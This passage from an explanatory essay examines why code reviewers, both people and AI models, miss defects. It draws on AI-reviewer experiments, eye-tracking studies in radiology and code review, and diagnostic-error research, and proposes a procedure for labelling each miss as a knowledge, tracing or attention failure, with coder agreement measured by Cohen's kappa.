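A third experiment tested four AI reviewers on five more conventions. One bug swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require, giving jets 45 minutes instead of 30 and piston aircraft 30 instead of 45. Google's Gemini caught the bug in all five runs, while Claude missed it in all five and called the swapped values correct. Giving a reviewer the missing fact may not be enough if they already hold a false belief, because they also have to give up that belief.

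One function contained an unused import that hinted at the bug. Amazon's reviewer caught the bug in all five runs with the import, but in only two of five after Zietsman removed it. Each experiment used five functions, so Zietsman describes the results as only an indication. Repeated runs on the same bug don't add new kinds of error.

Shen and colleagues varied effort instead of knowledge. At low effort, Opus accepted 37 of the 55 wrong patches (67%), and at high effort it accepted 25 (45%). It rejected 2 of the 35 correct patches at both settings, so d′ rose from about 1.1 to 1.7. The d′ values are rough because there were so few false alarms, but they suggest that Opus got better at telling good patches from bad rather than just rejecting patches more readily.

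Opus had no internet access, so the additional effort couldn't bring in outside facts. This suggests failures of tracing or attention at low effort but doesn't establish them, because higher effort also gave the model more opportunity to find facts in the project's files or recall them from training.

Other accepted patches fit neither cause. Across all three models and effort settings, reviewers accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews the comments described the defect that made the patch wrong. The reviewers may have judged that the task didn't require the behaviour the patch got wrong. Without the 32 patches that may have failed only because a test was too strict, the gain from low to high effort is no longer statistically significant.

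Two of the three researchers have a commercial interest in AI review. Shen develops Trust My Bot, a system that runs coding agents and has an AI review their changes, and Zhang belongs to the same organization. Independent researchers should repeat the study, even though its results don't make such reviews look good. Every setting accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches.

Neither experiment measures how often people miss errors for each reason. A model may know the rules of bond trading, aviation and shipping, while a human reviewer may know one of these fields or none. Boundary bugs were the easy cases for Claude, but many participants in Fregnan and colleagues' file-order experiment missed one. Raising a model's effort setting also differs from asking a person to try harder. The model generates more text and runs more commands, whereas a person who spends longer on a review also gets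 tired and may spend the extra time on the wrong file.

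## Can a miss be classified afterwards?

Most misses are discovered long after the review, when it is too late to give the reviewer a missing fact or a trace and see whether they then find the error. Suppose somebody discovers that the program with the `setTimeout` call retries after 30 milliseconds instead of 30 seconds. The only evidence left is the record of a colleague approving it. Sometimes that record is enough to identify the cause, but often it is consistent with more than one.

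### What a finished review leaves behind

A reviewer's comments are the most direct evidence of why they missed an error. The participant who judged MD5 a good choice, for example, clearly lacked a fact. Comments can also rule out all three causes, as when Shen and colleagues' AI reviewers described a defect and accepted the patch anyway. The absence of a comment is harder to interpret, because the reviewer may have checked the line or skipped it.

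Logs can show which files a reviewer opened. A reviewer who never opened `config.js` can't have followed the value 30 from there to `setTimeout`. If they did open it, the logs don't show whether they read the value or followed it.

A record of the code a reviewer ran can reveal more about why they missed an error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect without any visible failure. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks, didn't produce evidence that could expose the defect, or misread the evidence they had. A generic check of the retry program would be to start it and see that it sends a request. A more useful test would make the request fail and time the next attempt. A reviewer who saw the rapid attempts and blamed the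 network already had the evidence, so telling them to test a failed request wouldn't have helped.

Project records cover many more reviews but contain less detail about each. Paul and colleagues' statistical model of security reviews in Chromium OS had an AUC of 0.91, so given one review that caught a defect and one that missed a defect, it would rate the first as more likely to have caught it 91% of the time. But the model relies on features such as the number of directories in the change, so it can predict a miss without showing what the reviewer needed to catch the defect.

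Researchers can also ask reviewers to think aloud. A remark such as "Thirty seconds, fine" reveals a belief that no log would contain. But researchers have to plan the recording in advance, and talking may change how carefully reviewers read. Reviewers also can't mention a possibility that never occurred to them.

### What gaze shows in radiology

Eye trackers record *fixations*, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. In 1978, Kundel, Nodine and Carmody used them to study clinicians who were searching chest X-rays for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. They divided the misses into three types. Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019), in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, give the cut-offs and the results:

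| Type of miss | Where the clinician looked | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Search error | Never within 2.8 degrees of the nodule | 30% |
| Recognition error | Within 2.8 degrees, for less than 600 milliseconds | 25% |
| Decision error | Within 2.8 degrees, for more than 600 milliseconds | 45% |

On a screen 60 centimetres away, 2.8 degrees is about 3 centimetres. The idea is that a clinician who looks only briefly hasn't recognized anything unusual, while one who looks longer has noticed something and judged it normal. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, report that other studies found similar proportions.

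In 70% of these misses, the clinician had looked at the nodule, but people can look at something without noticing it. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla into a set of lung scans. Of 24 radiologists, 20 failed to notice it, although their eyes rested on it for an average of 329 milliseconds. They were looking for small, round, white nodules. They all knew what a gorilla looks like, so missing knowledge doesn't explain why they missed it.

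*From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* points out that different abnormalities take different amounts of time to recognize, so a single 600-millisecond cut-off may also put some misses in the wrong group.

Showing clinicians where they had looked longest could help test what "decision error" means. According to *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, performance improved by 16% when clinicians read an image a second time with this feedback. If a clinician catches a nodule only because somebody points to it, the original miss was an attention miss by the definition used here, even if the clinician had looked there for several seconds. But some of the improvement may come from the second reading itself, and Wu and Wolfe note that gaze feedback may not be useful in other settings.

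### What gaze shows in code review

No published study of code review appears to have divided misses in this way, and radiology's cut-off would not work for code because nearly every miss would count as a decision error. Correia, Pinto-Albuquerque and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Industrial Cybersecurity Training*, tracked the eyes of 12 security professionals as they reviewed five short C++ programs. One program wrote data past the end of the memory set aside for it. Participants looked at the faulty lines for an average of 51 seconds, 85 times the radiology cut-off, yet only two found the flaw.

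Across the five programs, participants who missed a flaw looked at the faulty lines for longer, on average, than those who found it, possibly because people who find a flaw can stop looking for it. The study's heatmaps, which show where participants looked most, suggest the opposite pattern for most of the programs, but they may not be reliable. The caption of one refers to participants who missed the SQL injection, but according to the results table, all 12 found it.

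Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed Python code. Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at complex code when it was labelled as AI-written. But their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length, which the researchers interpret as no change in thoroughness. The code contained planted faults, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone found them.

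A better cut-off still wouldn't separate missing knowledge from failed tracing. Suppose two reviewers each look at `setTimeout(retry, delay(failures))` for 20 seconds. One has lost the trace and is struggling to remember what `delay` returns. The other has correctly worked out that it returns 30, but doesn't know that `setTimeout` takes milliseconds and is wondering whether 30 seconds is long enough. An eye tracker records the same long look for both.

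The order in which a reviewer looks at the code may help a little. Repeated trips between `client.js` and `config.js` suggest that the reviewer is trying to follow the value, but a reviewer who doesn't know the unit might make the same trips looking for a comment that states it. With a delocalized defect like this one, a reviewer can also look at every relevant line for a long time and never connect them.

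If a reviewer never looked at a file, they didn't trace the code through it. Missing knowledge may still be why they skipped it, because someone who thinks `setTimeout` counts in seconds has less reason to check where the number comes from.

### What reviewers say about their own misses

People are poor at remembering where they have looked. In another experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places where they thought their eyes had rested. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else would have looked. A code review lasts longer and may leave better memories, but a reviewer's recollection of checking a line is still weak evidence that they did.

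To explain a miss, reviewers have to remember what they did and also judge what they would have done with a particular fact or hint. They usually make that judgment after learning the answer, as the reviewers in Braz and colleagues' study did.

A better method is to test what reviewers know before revealing the error. The question "What unit does `setTimeout` use?" could appear among ten others about the same language. A wrong answer is good evidence that the reviewer lacked the fact. A right answer is weaker evidence that they had it in mind, because a question can remind people of a fact they didn't think of during the review.

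### One hundred diagnostic errors

Doctors have been classifying mistakes after the fact for decades. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber et al., 2005) examined 100 wrong, missed or late diagnoses found through autopsies, quality checks and voluntary reports. Ninety of the patients were harmed, including 33 who died. The researchers read the records and, where they could, interviewed the doctors.

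They divided the contributing factors into three groups: "no fault", such as a disease with misleading symptoms; system-related, such as poor communication; and cognitive. *Diagnostic errors by medical students* explains that the cognitive group consists of faulty knowledge, faulty data gathering and faulty synthesis, which means drawing the wrong conclusion from the available information.

System-related factors contributed to 65 cases and cognitive factors to 74, while seven cases involved only no-fault factors. Of the other 93 cases, 46 had both system-related and cognitive factors (65 + 74 − 93). Graber and colleagues listed 548 system-related or cognitive factors in these 93 cases, or about six per case.

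Faulty synthesis was the most common cognitive problem, while faulty knowledge was uncommon, at about 3%. The most common single cause was *premature closure*, in which a doctor settles on a diagnosis and stops considering alternatives.

Some cases of premature closure may hide missing knowledge. For example, a heart attack can feel like indigestion. A doctor who knows this but diagnoses indigestion without checking has stopped too early, but the record may look the same if the doctor never learned it. The low share also may not apply to code, because programmers often review calls to libraries they have never used.

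### How hindsight affects the classification

Graber and colleagues knew that every diagnosis they examined had gone wrong. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* warns that people who know the outcome overestimate how likely the correct diagnosis seemed at the time.

Knowing the outcome also changes which causes people see. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, asked 37 physicians to read eight cases and pick out the cognitive biases in each from a list. The outcome implied a correct diagnosis in half of the cases and a wrong one in the other half. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis seemed correct and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. They also showed almost no agreement on which biases were present.

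McAleese and colleagues informally ranked the reasons contractors missed bugs, but they already knew what the bugs were, so their ranking may have the same problem. Someone who knows that the retry program's error is in the unit sees one suspicious number, while the reviewer saw hundreds of lines, any of which might have been wrong. Hindsight may therefore make a miss look like carelessness when the reviewer had no particular reason to suspect that line.

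### A procedure for classifying a miss

*Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* describes a study that recorded which test results each physician looked at, how long they spent on them and how they explained their diagnosis. This evidence is much like that from a code review. But one investigator coded all the errors and assigned each one a single cause, even if several had contributed.

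A procedure for code review could allow for several causes and for uncertainty:

1. Before reading the record of the review, write down the fewest facts a reviewer needs to see the error.
2. Write down the shortest chain of steps that leads from the code to the error.
3. For each fact and step, note whether the reviewer had it, lacked it or left no evidence either way, and quote the evidence.
4. If only a fact was missing, call the error a knowledge miss. If only a step was missing or wrong, call it a tracing miss. If the reviewer lacked both, write "both". If they had the facts and could have followed the steps but never started, call it an attention miss. Otherwise, write "cannot tell".

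For the retry bug, the fact is the unit, and the steps lead from `wait` through `delay(1)` to `setTimeout(retry, 30)`. Here are five invented reviewers who all approved the code:

| What the record contains | Fact | Steps | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened all three files and wrote, "30 × 1, so it waits 30 seconds. Good." | Lacked | Had | Knowledge |
| Opened all three files and wrote, "This needs milliseconds, and `delay(1)` returns 30,000." | Had | Went wrong | Tracing |
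| Corrected another `setTimeout` from 5 to 5,000, but never opened `config.js` or `delay.js` | Had | Never started | Attention |
| Asked, "Is this in seconds? And what does `delay` return?", got no answer and approved | Lacked | Lacked | Both |
| Opened all three files and wrote, "Looks good." | No evidence | No evidence | Cannot tell |

More evidence can change a label. Suppose the first reviewer's own code, written a week earlier, uses `setTimeout(save, 5000)` for a five-second delay. Then the reviewer probably knew the unit and forgot to apply it, so the miss looks more like a lapse of attention. The third label depends on the chain being short. If it had thirty steps instead of three, we couldn't assume the reviewer would have followed them all correctly, and "cannot tell" would be a safer label.

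Researchers can test for hindsight bias by including reviews in which somebody caught the bug and cutting off every record at the same early point, before anyone reports the bug. The people classifying the records shouldn't know which reviews ended in a catch. If they find missing facts and failed steps just as often in reviews that caught the bug as in reviews that missed it, those labels don't explain the misses.

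The "cannot tell" cases belong in the results. Suppose that out of 100 misses, coders attribute 25 to knowledge and 15 to tracing, and can't classify the other 60. The true share of knowledge misses could be anywhere from 25% to 85%. Leaving out the 60 would give 63% (25 of 40), which is probably too high, because a reviewer who believes something false may write it in a comment, while one who never looked at a line usually leaves no written evidence.

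### Do two coders agree?

If two people independently classify the same misses, their agreement shows how far the labels depend on who assigns them. Suppose two coders sort 100 misses into three categories:

| | Second coder: knowledge | Second coder: tracing | Second coder: attention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: knowledge | 38 | 8 | 4 | 50 |
| First coder: tracing | 8 | 19 | 3 | 30 |
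| First coder: attention | 4 | 3 | 13 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 38 + 19 + 13 = 70 misses. But they would agree on some even if they assigned labels at random in these proportions. Both would choose knowledge in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases, tracing in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, and attention in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, which makes 38% in total. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the coders achieved:

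κ = (0.70 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The coders' agreement here is about halfway between the two. In the table, 16 of the 30 disagreements are between knowledge and tracing, so the definitions of those two categories need work.

Kappa can be low even when coders agree on most cases. If both coders put 90% of the misses in one category and 5% in each of the other two, they would agree 81.5% of the time by chance. Actual agreement of 85% would then give a kappa of only 0.19. A high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are right. Two coders who treat every long look as a sign of missing knowledge will agree with each other even if that rule is wrong.

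### Letting a model assign the causes

A model can classify far more misses than people have time to read. In *Beyond Output Correctness*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to study the mistakes of three automatic evaluators that score AI models' reasoning about code. On the CodeRQ-Bench dataset, the evaluators gave a high score to faulty reasoning 709 times and a low score to correct reasoning 360 times. GPT-5.2 explained each mistake, turned the explanations into labels and grouped the labels into five categories. The researchers reviewed a random sample of 65 cases and judged the diagnosis and labels valid in 61 (94%).

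One category covers evaluators that didn't check claims against evidence such as API documentation. Of the mistakes in this category, 85.4% were misses and the rest were false alarms. This doesn't mean that unchecked claims caused 85.4% of all misses. The category also doesn't separate missing knowledge from inattention, because an evaluator may have learned the relevant fact in training and failed to apply it.

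GPT-5.2 had the correct verdict when it wrote its explanations, so it had the same hindsight as Zwaan and colleagues' physicians. People then checked the finished explanations, but accepting an explanation is easier than producing the same one independently, and a different one might have seemed just as valid. For two of the datasets, three experts had independently judged whether the reasoning was correct, and they agreed almost perfectly (0.91 and 0.95 on a version of kappa for more than two coders), but Li and colleagues report no agreement figure for the causes.

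The categories also overlap, and some describe how an evaluator works rather than why it missed a particular error. For example, the evaluator SocREval always compares the reasoning with an answer it has generated itself. GPT-5.2 attributed many of SocREval's misses to this comparison, but SocREval makes the same comparison when it catches an error.

Li and colleagues then built a new evaluator that can search the web for technical facts, and it distinguished correct from faulty reasoning better than the older ones. But it also adjusts its scores when a task is ambiguous, so we can't tell from the improvement how many of the 709 misses happened because an evaluator lacked a fact.
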